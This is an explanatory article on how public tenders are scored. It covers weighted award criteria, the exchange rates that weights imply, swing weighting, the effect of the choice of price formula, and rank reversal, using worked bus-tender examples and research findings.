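# Value judgements in automated award criteria: how tender scoring weighs price, quality, local content and risk

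## How is a tender scored, and which steps can be automated?

Public procurement is the purchase of goods, services and building works by public authorities, from school meals to bridges. It amounts to about 2 trillion euros a year in the European Union, or 14 per cent of gross domestic product, according to ECOS (2026), an environmental organisation that works on technical standards. For most large contracts, the authority holds a tender. It publishes a description of what it wants, firms submit bids, and the authority compares them by rules announced in advance. EU law calls the body that runs the tender and signs the contract the "contracting authority"; a plainer name is "public buyer".

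A buyer can award a contract on price alone. Many buyers will also pay more for a better product or a more dependable supplier, so they need a way to weigh price against quality, usually a points system. The buyer marks each bid on every award criterion (a feature used to compare bids, such as price or quality), multiplies each mark by a weight, adds up the results and ranks the bids by their totals.

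### From specification to award

Before any bids arrive, the buyer writes a specification, which sets out what it needs and the minimum that every bid must meet. For buses, this might include the number of seats, the range and a latest delivery date. The buyer then chooses the award criteria and decides how much weight to give each one. Article 67 of the European Union's *Directive 2014/24/EU* (2014) requires buyers to publish those weights, with narrow exceptions.

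Two official guides use the same exercise to set the weights of award criteria. Staff compare the criteria in pairs and count how often each is judged more important. In both guides' examples, four criteria receive counts of 0, 1, 2 and 3. *Application of Rated Criteria* (2026), which the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD) wrote for the public bodies that borrow from it, converts those counts into weights of 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent. *Guidelines for Choosing the Most Economically Advantageous Tender* (2019), from SIGMA, a joint programme of the OECD and the EU, converts them into 5, 15, 30 and 50 per cent. A computer could do the counting, but the counts don't determine the percentages, which both guides leave to discussion among staff. The split between price and non-price criteria is even less fixed. For contracts of 10 million euros or more, the EBRD's illustrative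 range for the non-price criteria is 10 to 40 per cent if the buyer considers the risk low, and 50 to 80 per cent if it considers the risk high. The bank calls the final weighting "ultimately a matter of procurement judgement".

After the deadline, the buyer screens bidders before comparing their bids. *Choosing the most economically advantageous tender using a multi-criteria decision analysis approach* (Lehtonen and Virtanen, 2022) sets out the order under EU rules. The buyer excludes firms on grounds such as unpaid taxes, checks that the rest meet selection criteria such as financial standing, and then checks that each bid complies with the specification. Each check is pass or fail. The EBRD tells buyers not to assess the same thing twice, so a firm with ten times the required turnover should get no credit for it when bids are scored.

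An evaluation committee scores the surviving bids. A formula turns each bid price into a mark, so marking price requires no opinion, but marking quality does. The EBRD's sample quality scale runs from 0 to 5, with a description for each level. For a bidder's proposed team, a 4 requires an allocation of effort that is "broadly credible", while a 3 fits one that is "generic or only partly justified". Each evaluator marks alone and writes down reasons, then the committee discusses the outliers and takes the average. The EBRD's example of an outlier is a score more than 2 points away from the mean or median, which is a loose threshold on a scale of 0 to 5. If three evaluators gave the same bid a 5 (excellent), a 3 (adequate) and a 1 (poor), none of those scores would trigger a discussion. Under the European Commission's *Public Procurement Guidance for Practitioners* (2018), the committee meets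 to agree on a ranking, and the chair decides if the members cannot agree.

The scores are then added up to rank the tenders. The committee recommends a winner, but the buyer makes the award decision. The buyer gives the losing bidders its reasons and waits at least ten days before signing the contract, so that they have time to challenge the result.

### The weighted sum

In symbols, the total of a bid *b* is

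T(b) = w₁m₁(b) + w₂m₂(b) + … + wₙmₙ(b)

Here n is the number of award criteria. Bid b gets a mark from 0 to 100 on each criterion, written m₁(b) for the first, m₂(b) for the second, and so on. The weight of the first criterion is w₁, written as a fraction, so a published weight of 30 per cent becomes 0.30. The weights add up to 1. Each product, such as w₁m₁(b), is the number of points the bid gets on that criterion, and T(b) is their sum, which also lies between 0 and 100.

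In an invented example, a city buying buses sets weights of 50 for price, 30 for quality, 10 for local content (the share of a bid's value that comes from a favoured territory) and 10 for risk. A high risk mark means a safe bid. The example includes local content only to show the arithmetic and does not address whether a buyer may lawfully score it. The city calculates each bid's price mark with the formula that SIGMA describes as the most popular, which is 100 times the lowest price divided by the bid's price.

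| Bid | Price (million euros) | Price mark | Quality mark | Local content mark | Risk mark | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 100.0 | 50 | 20 | 60 | 73.0 |
| B | 12 | 83.3 | 90 | 40 | 80 | 80.7 |
| C | 14 | 71.4 | 80 | 90 | 50 | 73.7 |

Bid B gets 41.7 points for price, 27 for quality, 4 for local content and 8 for risk. It wins with 80.7, although it costs 2 million euros more than A. Bid C, the most expensive, comes second, less than a point ahead of the next bid. B leads by about 7 points, which is only slightly more than one level on the marking scale for quality. On a scale of 0 to 5, one level corresponds to 20 marks out of 100, or 6 points in the total for quality, so a committee's choice between a 4 and a 5 for B's buses could account for most of B's lead.

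Small choices in the arithmetic matter too. In the EBRD's worked example, the non-price criteria count for 80 per cent, and Participant C does best on them, with 380 of a possible 500 points. Before applying the 80 per cent weight, the bank rescales every bidder's non-price score so that C's 380 becomes 100. Participant C then beats Participant B, which has the better price score, by 1.48 points. Without the rescaling, C would still win, but by only 0.47 points.

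Dobes and Bennett, two Australian economists, object to adding marks for different criteria, which they compare to adding apples and oranges. Specialists in multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA), the field that studies choices with several competing goals, reply that a mark expresses how much the buyer values a given level of performance, not a physical quantity, and that values can share a scale. But as Lehtonen and Virtanen explain, a plain sum represents the buyer's preferences only if the buyer's ordering of the levels on one criterion does not depend on the level of another. Suppose one firm offers a ten-year warranty and another a three-year one, and both are likely to go bankrupt within three years. The longer warranty is then worth almost nothing extra, yet its extra marks still count in full. In such cases Lehtonen and Virtanen suggest a more complex function, such as a multiplicative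 one, or a single criterion that covers both features.

### Three kinds of automation

Lehtonen and Virtanen cite an estimate that the average tender in Europe takes 123 person-days, worth about 28,000 euros, and that bidders bear three quarters of this cost. Software that helps only the buyer can therefore reduce just the remaining quarter, about 7,000 euros. The tasks it can take over depend on the kind of software.

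People enter the prices, marks and weights, and a spreadsheet only calculates the totals and ranks the tenders. The same inputs always give the same result, and anyone who has them can repeat the calculation by hand. *Module 7* (2024), a government training manual, describes British rules under which a buyer may state the importance of its criteria as a ranking, or in words such as "High" and "Medium-Low". Somebody has to turn those words into numbers before any formula can run.

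Rule-based e-procurement software can also assign marks wherever a bid contains something measurable. For example, in the 1997 Helsinki bus tender that led to the European Court of Justice's *Concordia Bus Finland* judgment (2002), the city added 2.5 points for a bus with nitrogen oxide emissions below 4 grams per kilowatt-hour, 3.5 points if they were below 2 grams, and one point for external noise under 77 decibels. A program could apply that rule without human judgement, but people first had to write it and decide that the cleaner engine deserved 3.5 points rather than 1 or 10.

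Scoring is most fully automated in an electronic auction, where bidders lower their prices or improve other values while software re-ranks them. Article 35 of the same European Union directive requires a full evaluation of the bids before the auction and a published formula that contains the weights of all the criteria. If bidder C cut its price from 14 to 11.7 million euros and the other bids stayed the same, C's total would rise to 80.74 and it would take the lead from B, which has 80.67. The article excludes contracts for intellectual work, such as the design of building works, that automatic methods cannot rank.

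Rule-based software can hide a choice in its default settings. Lehtonen and Virtanen report that electronic tendering systems in Finland use a price formula of the lowest-price type by default, so a buyer who leaves the setting unchanged is still choosing how to score price. The law also limits automation. Some buyers used to calculate a minimum price by formula and automatically reject every bid below it. The European Commission calls this unlawful because the buyer must first let the bidder explain a suspiciously low price.

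A large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce text in response to instructions, can work on the written proposal, which the other two cannot handle. The buyer supplies the bidder's text, the criterion and the marking scale, and the model returns a proposed mark, usually with reasons. Nobody has written down the rule that leads from the text to a 3 or a 4, because it lies in the model's parameters, the numbers set by training. A buyer can run the model again, but cannot trace the mark back to a line in a rulebook, as a bidder can with the price mark. In the bus tender, a language model might propose the marks for quality and risk while a spreadsheet handled the price, but a person would still have to specify that quality and risk carry 40 of the 100 points.

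### Two senses of "objective"

Points systems have a reputation for objectivity, which can mean that the buyer applies the same rule to every bidder or that the rule itself contains no value judgement.

EU procurement law is mostly concerned with applying award criteria consistently. According to *Is the cheapest tender the most economically advantageous?*, a summary of the SIAC Construction case by the law firm CMS, the court requires buyers to apply the criteria "objectively and uniformly to all tenderers". The European Court of Justice's *TNS Dimarso* judgment (2016) quotes a recital that links "objective criteria" to transparency, non-discrimination and equal treatment. Neither case requires a scoring rule to be free of value judgements.

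The Helsinki bus case shows that a scoring rule can apply equally to every bidder and still express a policy choice. The contract went to HKL, the city's own bus operator, although its price under the city's formula was about 0.3 per cent above the lowest, which came from a competitor later called Concordia. HKL won on its fleet, which scored 2.94 points against −1.44 for Concordia's cheapest offer. With that advantage it could have charged about 5 per cent more than the lowest price and still won. Concordia complained that only HKL could in practice offer gas-powered buses, because Finland's only filling station for them could supply about 15 and HKL had just ordered 11. The European Court of Justice nevertheless found the criteria "objective and applied without distinction to all tenders", and noted that Concordia had won another route for which the city required gas-powered buses. The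 Finnish Competition Council had earlier described the preference for low-pollution buses as "an environment policy decision".

In the bus example, changing the weights while keeping every mark the same changes the winner. The original weights gave the contract to B. With weights of 80 for price, 10 for quality, 5 for local content and 5 for risk, A wins with 89.0 points. With weights of 40, 20, 35 and 5, C wins with 78.6. All three sets of weights treat the bidders identically, so identical treatment alone cannot determine the winner. Objectivity in the first sense is still worth having, because a buyer that fixes its weights before opening the bids cannot change them afterwards to help a favourite, but it does not provide objectivity in the second sense. Dobes and Bennett argue that subjectivity enters even earlier, when the analyst chooses what to score. However objective the analyst means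 to be, they write, "the criteria chosen will inevitably suffer from subjectivity".

Some features can be converted into money without a value judgement. SIGMA's example compares a printer that costs 250 euros and uses toner cartridges at 75 euros each with one that costs 325 euros and uses cartridges at 49 euros. After twelve cartridges, the first has cost 1,150 euros and the second 913. No weight is needed, and the only uncertain input is how much the office will print, which is a forecast and not a preference. A city could treat the fuel consumption of its buses the same way, but not a domestic assembly line, because no bill shows what local production is worth to the city.

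## What does a percentage weight mean?

The weights nevertheless put a price on local production, as they do on quality and risk. In the bus example, price has a weight of 50 per cent and quality 30 per cent. Specialists in MCDA think that saying the city cares more about price than about quality means very little without specifying how much price and how much quality, although most people would read the weights that way.

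Pöyhönen's (1998) Finnish doctoral thesis, *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, describes a job-hunter whose most important goal is a high salary, but who would still turn down an otherwise worse job that pays ten markkas (less than two euros) more. Lehtonen and Virtanen make the same point about cars. A buyer who calls price four times as important as top speed has to specify the ranges of prices and speeds being compared, such as 15,000 to 20,000 euros and 150 to 200 kilometres per hour.

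### Weights as exchange rates

In a weighted sum, a gain on one criterion can make up for a loss on another, and the weights set the terms. If a bid loses one mark on quality, its total falls by 0.3 points. It can recover them with 0.6 marks on price or 3 marks on local content. In general, the total stays the same if

w₁ × (marks lost on criterion 1) = w₂ × (marks gained on criterion 2)

so w₁/w₂ is the number of marks on criterion 2 that make up for one lost mark on criterion 1. Keeney (2002), in *Common mistakes in making value trade-offs*, uses the term "value trade-off" for the gain on one objective that compensates for a loss on another.

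Each weight is also the number of points a bid gains when its mark on that criterion rises from 0 to 100. The meaning of a quality weight of 30 therefore depends on how good a bus marked 0 is and how good a bus marked 100 is. If the city changes its marking scale so that only an exceptional bus gets 100, where a good one used to, the same improvement in quality earns fewer points. The city is then willing to pay less for that improvement, although the published weight is still 30.

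To value quality marks in euros, we have to convert price points back into money. The lowest bid is 10 million euros, so a bid of P million gets 50 × 10/P = 500/P points for price. For small price changes, the score changes by 500/P² points per million euros, which is 3.47 points at B's price of 12 million and 2.55 points at C's price of 14 million. Ten quality marks are worth 3 points, and dividing 3 by these rates gives about 0.86 million euros at B's price and 1.18 million at C's.

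These are rates for small changes. B would actually have to cut its price by 0.81 million to gain 3 points, and could raise it by 0.93 million before it lost 3. The general formula, with the weights as fractions and Pₘᵢₙ as the lowest price, is

value of Δ quality marks = (w_quality × Δ × P²) / (100 × w_price × Pₘᵢₙ)

Ten quality marks are worth a third more to the higher-priced bidder because the price formula divides by the bid price. Nobody at the city decided on this difference, and another formula would give different rates from the same weights.

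At this exchange rate, the winner, B, could have raised its price by about 2.4 million euros, to 14.4 million, and still finished just ahead of C.

### How far the weights must move to change the winner

The winner changes well before price weighs 80 per cent or local content 35. If the city raises the weight of price and shrinks the other three weights in proportion, A overtakes B once price weighs more than about 66 per cent. C can never win this way, because B is cheaper and scores higher on the other three criteria combined. But if the city keeps price at 50 per cent and moves 12 points of weight from quality to local content, C wins.

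| Weights (price / quality / local content / risk) | A | B | C | Ten quality marks at 12 million euros | Ten local content marks at 12 million euros |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 30 / 10 / 10 | 73.0 | **80.7** | 73.7 | 0.86 million | 0.29 million |
| 66 / 20.4 / 6.8 / 6.8 | **81.6** | 81.5 | 73.0 | 0.45 million | 0.15 million |
| 50 / 18 / 22 / 10 | 69.4 | 74.7 | **74.9** | 0.52 million | 0.63 million |

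The last two columns are more useful for a discussion among staff than the percentages. Few people have a view on whether price deserves 50 or 66 per cent, but a transport department could have an informed view on whether a bus that is ten marks better is worth an extra 860,000 or 450,000 euros, because it knows what the ten marks stand for.

### Nominal and effective weight

A criterion's published percentage is its nominal weight. Its effective weight is how much it separates the bids received. If quality has a nominal weight of 30% and all the bids' quality marks lie between 85 and 90, quality can separate them by at most 5 × 0.30 = 1.5 points. One way to calculate effective weights is to multiply each criterion's nominal weight by the gap between its best and worst marks, then divide each result by the total.

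| Criterion | Nominal weight (%) | Lowest and highest mark | Points between them | Effective weight (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 50 | 71.4 and 100 | 14.3 | 39 |
| Quality | 30 | 50 and 90 | 12.0 | 33 |
| Local content | 10 | 20 and 90 | 7.0 | 19 |
| Risk | 10 | 50 and 80 | 3.0 | 8 |

Local content and risk have the same nominal weight, but local content separates the three bus bids more than twice as much.

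Lehtonen and Virtanen applied this calculation to a real tender in which the Finnish Defence Forces bought small drones. The published weights were 60 for price, 40 for quality, 30 for a field test and 10 for life-cycle costs, which come to 43, 29, 21 and 7 per cent. Four bids reached the scoring stage, with prices from 10.5 to 29.6 million euros, so the most expensive got only 35 per cent of the available price points. Bids earned quality points for more than 100 optional features, and even the worst bid earned about six sevenths as many as the best. As a result, price accounted for about 75 per cent of the differences between the bids and quality for 11 per cent.

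Research on composite indices, which combine several measurements into one score, offers a statistical version of this idea. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) gives the example of a university dean who assigns equal weight to publications, teaching and administrative work. If publication scores have a variance of 7, the other two have a variance of 1, and all three are uncorrelated, publications account for seven ninths of the variance in the totals. Even if all three scores vary equally, a correlation of 0.7 between teaching and administration gives each of those almost three times as much influence as publications, measured by the squared correlation with the total.

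A study of six published indices found that a component's weight can differ from its influence on the scores. In the 2009 Human Development Index, which ranks countries, school enrolment had a weight of 11 per cent and income per head 33 per cent, but the two had almost the same influence. In a 2008 world university ranking, the ratio of teachers to students had a weight of 20 per cent and about 9 per cent of the influence. In some cases, no set of positive weights could have produced the influence the designers wanted, because of how the data were correlated.

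A tender can have the same problem if firms that write good proposals also get good risk marks. But three or four bids are too few to estimate a correlation, so a buyer can't do much more than compare the ranges.

A low effective weight is appropriate if every bidder offers equally good buses, because price should then decide the award. It is a fault if the buses differ but the committee, out of politeness or caution, has scored them all between 85 and 90. It is also a fault if the buyer told bidders that quality would matter and then used a scale that kept it from affecting the result. In the drone tender, a bidder who read that quality counted for 29 per cent could easily have spent too much on it.

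### Swing weighting

The usual remedy in MCDA is to ask about ranges directly. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, a British government guide updated in 2024, forbids analysts to derive weights from importance alone. In its example of choosing a family car, safety is important but should get a low weight if the shortlisted cars are about equally safe. The guide recommends swing weighting, in which people judge the "swing" from the worst to the best level on each criterion.

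For the buses, the procedure would go like this.

1. The staff write down the range for each criterion: a price of 14 to 10 million euros, quality marks from 50 to 90, local content from 20 to 90 and risk from 50 to 80.
2. They imagine a bid that is at the worst level on everything. It costs 14 million and has marks of 50, 20 and 50.
3. They decide which single criterion they would most like to move to its best level. Suppose they choose price. That swing gets a rating of 100.
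4. They rate the other swings against it. Suppose they give quality 80, risk 40 and local content 30.
5. They divide each rating by the sum, 250. The weights are 40 per cent for price, 32 for quality, 16 for risk and 12 for local content.
6. They vary the weights to see whether the ranking changes, and discuss any disagreement that affects the result.

The staff can easily check the ratings against money if each euro saved has the same value. The price swing is 4 million euros, so a rating of 80 means the staff would pay 3.2 million to raise quality from 50 to 90 marks. If that sounds like too much, they can lower the rating. The weights only work if marks run from 0 at the worst level to 100 at the best. Under the city's own price formula, a bid of 14 million still gets 71 marks, so a weight of 40 would give the price swing only 11 points instead of 40.

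In the British guide's example of step 6, raising one criterion's weight from 50 to 60 per cent and lowering two others moves option C from second place to first, by 83 points to 82.5. The reversal also depends on a mark of 80 that an earlier table in the guide gives as 40. If the mark is 40, option A wins under both sets of weights.

A public buyer, unlike a house-hunter, must choose weights before it knows the bids. Lehtonen and Virtanen suggest using market consultations to find plausible ranges. Matos, Cruz and Branco (2024), in *Digitalization and Tender Evaluation in Construction Projects*, asked 15 construction experts to describe a "good" and a "neutral" level for each criterion. These levels fix the endpoints of the swing whatever the bidders offer. A bid can still fall outside the range. Extending the scale below zero would be logical, but Lehtonen and Virtanen report that a French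 court rejected negative scores because they might distort the published weights.

The Finnish researchers also tested the method on the drone tender. In 2020, after the purchase was complete, they held a half-day workshop with five people, including some who had drafted the original tender. The participants rated the quality swing at 100, the field test at 60, price at 50 and life-cycle costs at 40. Price therefore got a weight of 20 per cent, whereas it had accounted for 75 per cent of the differences in the real evaluation. The same bid won because it was best on all four criteria, but the second and third bids swapped places.

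Lehtonen and Virtanen conclude that the workshop captured the buyer's preferences better than the original rules had. They acknowledge that this rests on an assumption, and the new second place gives some reason for doubt. It went to a bid that cost 29.6 million euros, ahead of one that cost 12.6 million. The more expensive bid had 1,053 quality points against 1,028 and 19 field-test points out of 30 against 16, but its annual running costs were higher. The participants may really have wanted this. They said that top performance was the priority, and they were buying from a fixed budget, which gives staff little reason to save money within it. The researchers note that for the government as a whole a euro saved should count the same at any price. But the participants may also have failed to account for how wide the price range was, as people in experiments tend to do.

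### What people do when asked for weights

If a criterion's range is halved but still spans the full scale of points, its weight relative to the others should halve too. Otherwise each euro or kilometre counts twice as much as before. Researchers measure how well people adjust their weights with an index that is 1 for full adjustment and 0 for none.

In an early test by Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt, college students weighted the features of apartments and gas plant sites, and the ranges had a negligible effect on the weights. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (von Nitzsch and Weber, 1993) found that people adjusted their weights too little with both methods tested. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) reports an average index of 0.34 across eight such studies. In one of them, Fischer (1995) found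 an index of 0.12 for asking directly about importance, 0.62 for swing weighting, and 0.63 to 0.78 for trading one criterion off against another. So swing weighting is much better than asking about importance, but it still leaves more than a third of the correction undone.

Monat shows how much this can matter with three cars that cost 15,900, 16,000 and 16,100 dollars. The buyer gives price a weight of 70 per cent and fuel economy, performance and style 10 per cent each. The most expensive car is the best on everything except price. If price scores run from 0 for the most expensive car to 10 for the cheapest, the cheapest car wins by 7 to 3, although it saves the buyer only 200 dollars. With fully adjusted weights, price drops to 18 per cent and the most expensive car wins easily. With the partial adjustment that Fischer found for swing weighting, price gets 51 per cent and the cheapest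 car still wins, by about 5.1 to 4.9.

Dividing a criterion into parts also tends to raise its total weight when people weight all the detailed criteria at once. In data that Pöyhönen reports, one group of criteria averaged 47 per cent when participants weighted it as a whole and 64 per cent when they weighted its four parts separately. Someone drafting a tender could therefore raise the weight of quality by replacing it with "comfort", "accessibility", "reliability" and "design" before asking colleagues to distribute 100 points among the criteria.

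The averages make this look more regular than it is. One participant in the same data had almost identical weights both ways. In *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998) point out that averages over large groups drift towards equal weights and may not describe anyone in the group. In a later experiment, reported in *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees*, Pöyhönen, Vrolijk and Hämäläinen (2001) found that splitting a criterion could lower its weight as well as raise it.

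Pöyhönen's explanation is that people use numbers mainly to express a ranking, and pick them from whatever scale the method suggests. Someone told to give the least important of four criteria 10 points may answer 10, 20, 40 and 70. Told to give the most important one 100 points, the same person may answer 100, 90, 80 and 70. The ranking is the same, but the top criterion gets 50 per cent of the weight in the first case and 29 per cent in the second. The two official guides that turn identical counts into 40 and 50 per cent have the same problem, because a ranking doesn't determine how large the weights are.

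People may also simply give all the criteria similar weights. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* (Jacobi and Hobbs, 2007) models people as starting from an equal division and adjusting too little. But *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?* (Marttunen, Belton and Lienert, 2018) found no sign of this in 61 real environmental and energy decisions, although it did find that the structure of the list of criteria can substantially affect the weights. This evidence from real decisions deserves particular attention because most of the experiments used students who had nothing at stake.

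Asking people for trade-offs can also bias the weights. In *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory* (Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei, 2026), 336 people set weights for choosing an apartment by adjusting imaginary options until they were equally attractive. The weights depended significantly on whether the other criteria were compared with the most important one or the least important one. Using both comparisons reduced the bias.

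### What adding up takes for granted

Even perfect weights are valid only if adding is the right way to combine the marks, and it was not for the long warranty from a firm likely to go bankrupt. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written for British civil servants, gives a test for such cases. If the people setting the weights keep answering "it depends", the criteria probably overlap and need redefining.

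Adding the marks also lets high marks on some criteria make up for a weakness on any other. Suppose a fourth bidder offers buses at 10 million euros with full marks for local content and risk, but a quality mark of 36, which is nearer to "poor" than to "adequate" on the 0 to 5 scale. Its total is 50 + 10.8 + 10 + 10 = 80.8, and it beats B. The simplest protection is a minimum mark. A minimum of 50 for quality would exclude this bid, but it would also exclude a bid with a quality mark of 49, however low its price. A minimum of 60 would exclude A as well.

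Another option is to multiply the marks, each raised to the power of its weight, so that a very low mark sharply reduces the overall score. Under that rule, the fourth bidder gets 73.6 and B wins with 78.9. The Human Development Index switched from adding to multiplying in 2010 for this reason, as Paruolo and colleagues explain. The drawback for bidders is that the exchange rate between two criteria then changes with every mark.

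Outranking methods go further, dropping the total and comparing bids in pairs. In ELECTRE, a well-known family of these methods, one bid outranks another if the criteria on which it is at least as good together carry enough weight, and it is not so much worse on any criterion that a veto applies. The weights work like votes, and the size of a lead matters only when it crosses a threshold. With a required majority of 60 per cent, A and B both outrank C in the bus tender. But A is better than B on price, which carries 50 per cent of the weight, and B is better on the criteria that carry the other 50, so neither outranks the other and the city has no winner.

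Lehtonen and Virtanen also object that the thresholds are hard to elicit, that the weights are hard to interpret, and that comparing bids in pairs can let a losing bid affect how the others rank. A buyer that wants a veto can usually get most of a veto's effect by setting a minimum mark.

### The case for simple weights

Plain percentages still have practical advantages. Bidders and councillors understand them, and a small town that buys school meals has no specialist to run a workshop. Pöyhönen concluded that the weighting methods are equally acceptable in practice, provided that an analyst who knows their weak points guides the process. Monat defends importance weights outright. People hold fairly stable views about importance and are reluctant to adjust them, so he would adjust the scales instead. For televisions that cost 5,050 to 5,200 dollars, the buyer might decide that a price of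 4,000 dollars scores 10 and 6,000 scores 0. The three sets then score between 4 and 4.75 on price, and a difference of 150 dollars can't dominate the choice.

Monat's proposal gives up less than it seems to, because once the ends of the scale are set at 4,000 and 6,000 dollars, the weight applies to a known range and implies an exchange rate. A buyer can still choose the wrong ends, but it can see what it has chosen.

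The Government Analysis Function recommends leaving cost out of the weights and comparing it with the total benefit afterwards. If the weights of the bus example's three other criteria are scaled up to 100 per cent, A gets 46 marks, B 78 and C 76. C drops out because it costs more than B and scores lower. The city then has to decide whether B's 32 extra marks over A are worth 2 million euros, or 62,500 euros each. It could decide how much it would pay per mark before the tender opens, and comparing the bids this way takes a few minutes with a spreadsheet.

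## Can the price formula change the winner when the weights stay the same?

It can. The city buying buses could keep its weights of 50, 30, 10 and 10 and every mark for quality, local content and risk, and still choose a different supplier. B won with 80.7 points under a formula that divides the lowest price by each bid price. Some buyers instead give 100 marks to the lowest bid and 0 to the highest, and place the others on a straight line between them. Under that formula, A gets 100 marks for price, B gets 50 and C gets 0, so A wins with 73 points to B's 64 and C's 38.

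C's price also affects who wins, even though C comes last. If C asks for 18 million euros instead of 14 million, B's price lies a quarter of the way from the lowest bid to the highest, so its price mark rises from 50 to 75. B then beats A by 76.5 to 73, although neither has changed its bid. B wins whenever C asks for more than 16.25 million.

The value of quality also changes. In the first case, the 50 price points cover a range of 4 million euros, so ten quality marks, which earn 3 points, are worth 0.24 million. In the second case, the 50 points cover 8 million, so ten quality marks are worth 0.48 million.

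### The main families of formula

*A Comparative Study of Formulas for Choosing the Economically Most Advantageous Tender* (Stilger, Siderius and Van Raaij, 2017) collects 38 formulas from the literature and from Negometrix, a Dutch procurement services company that Siderius runs. Twenty-four use relative scoring, in which a bid's mark depends on the other bids. The other 14 use absolute scoring, in which the mark depends only on the bid itself and on values the buyer fixes in advance.

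The table applies seven formulas to the three bus bids. The last two formulas use the combined non-price marks calculated earlier: 46 for A, 78 for B and 76 for C.

| Formula | Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest price over bid price | 100 × lowest price / bid price | 73.0 | **80.7** | 73.7 |
| Distance from the lowest bid | 100 marks at the lowest price, 0 at twice that price | 73.0 | **79.0** | 68.0 |
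| Linear between lowest and highest bid | 100 marks at the lowest price, 0 at the highest | **73.0** | 64.0 | 38.0 |
| Distance from the average | 50 marks at the average price, one fewer for each per cent above it | 56.3 | **64.0** | 54.7 |
| Fixed scale | 100 marks at 8 million euros, 0 at 16 million | 60.5 | **64.0** | 50.5 |
| Quality turned into money | Price minus 100,000 euros per non-price mark; the lowest result wins | 5.4 million | **4.2 million** | 6.4 million |
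| Quality divided by price | Non-price marks per million euros | 4.6 | **6.5** | 5.4 |

The first formula is the one the British procurement lawyer Denfield meets most often, according to *Goldilocks and the three problems*. Price marks fall steeply just above the lowest price and more slowly further up, which hurts bids in the middle. Denfield's example has three bids, with price and quality weighted equally. The first costs 50 pounds and gets 50 quality marks, the second 75 pounds and 75 marks, and the third 100 pounds and 100 marks. The cheapest and most expensive bids both score 75 points, but the middle one scores only 70.8.

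The second formula avoids the curve, but it gives a negative mark to any bid above twice the lowest price. If the buyer rounds negative marks up to zero, a bid at three times the lowest price scores the same as one at twice. Stilger and colleagues list the formula based on the average price under the Scottish Government's name.

With a fixed scale or a money value for quality, the winner depends on a number that the city sets. A and B tie if a non-price mark is worth 62,500 euros, and A would win if the city valued it at less. A would also win on a fixed scale that covers less than 6.25 million euros, such as 10 to 15 million. Price has half the weight, so a price mark counts as much as a non-price mark, and on such a scale it is worth less than 62,500 euros.

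Dividing quality by price needs no weight for price. Denfield, in *How to use the quality-price ratio for procurement evaluations*, turned to this method after finding faults in all the other formulas. But it still implies an exchange rate between marks and money, equal to each bid's price divided by its marks. One extra mark is worth about 217,000 euros for A and 154,000 for B. A very cheap, poor bus also scores well. With 40 marks at 6 million euros, it would beat B by 6.7 marks per million euros to 6.5.

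Stilger and colleagues applied 27 of their formulas to 382 real tenders from 2011 and 2012. Each pair of formulas produced the same winner in 62 to 100 per cent of the tenders. The lowest-price formula and one that divides price by a power of quality produced different winners in 33 per cent of the tenders, and the lowest-price formula's winner was always the cheaper bid. These figures are limited because bidders wrote their bids for the formula the buyer announced and might have bid differently under another. The comparison also omits 11 formulas that need an extra input such as a reference price, so it covers most of the relative formulas but few of the absolute ones.

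### How a losing bid can decide the contract

Rank reversal occurs when a losing bid changes the winner by entering or leaving the competition. The lowest-price formula also allows it. The barrister Bowsher (2015) gives an example in *Random Effects of Scoring Price in a Tender Evaluation*, with weights of 60 for price and 40 for quality.

| Bidder | Price | Quality points | Total with three bids | Total with four bids |
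|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 38 | 83.0 | **75.5** |
| B | 350 | 32 | **83.4** | 74.9 |
| C | 300 | 20 | 80.0 | 70.0 |
| D | 250 | 15 | – | 75.0 |

Before D enters, B gets 6.4 more price points than A, which just outweighs A's 6-point lead on quality. D's low price cuts every other bidder's price points by a sixth, so B's price lead shrinks to 5.4 points and A wins.

In a Swedish study whose title means "a logical trap", Lunander (2009), in *En logisk fälla*, derived the point at which this happens. Take two bids, X and Y, of which Y costs more but has more points for the other criteria. Write P for their prices, N for their non-price points and w for the weight of price as a fraction. Under the lowest-price formula, the two bids tie if the lowest price in the tender is

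P* = (N_Y − N_X) × P_X × P_Y / (100 × w × (P_Y − P_X))

Lunander calls P* the shift price. In Bowsher's example it is 6 × 350 × 400 / (60 × 50) = 280, so B ranks ahead of A when the lowest price is above 280, and A ranks ahead when it is below. In the bus example, the formula gives a shift price of 19.2 million for A and B, far above the lowest bid, so no cheap losing bid could take the contract from B. Under the linear formula, X and Y tie when the gap between the highest and lowest prices equals 100 × w × (P_Y − P_X) / (N_Y − N_X). For A and B that is 6.25 million, which is why the winner changed when C's price passed 16.25 million.

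Some buyers score quality relative to the best bid as well. In 2009 two Swedish agencies bought IT consulting and marked each firm's staffing capacity against the largest offered. Accenture offered nearly thirteen times the average of the others, which left its rivals with almost no marks on that criterion. It asked the highest price but won the last of the five places on the contract. Lunander calculated that if Accenture had offered less than a quarter of that capacity, it would still have received full marks for capacity but would have finished eighth.

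Rank reversal has also led to a court case. A Dutch municipality chose supplier A, with B second and C third, and then dropped A because its product lacked a promised feature. It ran its relative formula again on the remaining two bids, and C won. B sued and lost, then lost again on appeal. According to Stilger and colleagues, the appeal court in Arnhem accepted the formula because all the bidders had known it, but criticised the municipality for not explaining what it would do if a supplier dropped out.

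### How often it happens

Three studies of real tenders seem to disagree about how often losing bids matter.

Schotanus, van den Engh and colleagues (2022), in *Supplier selection with rank reversal in public tenders*, collected 303 Dutch tenders, 211 of them suitable for their first test. They calculated that adding a fictional losing bid could change the winner in 19 per cent of the tenders without a minimum mark for quality, and in 8 per cent of those with one. Removing a bid changed the winner much less often. When they took out the lowest-priced bid, the winner changed in about 1 tender in 40 under the curved lowest-price formula.

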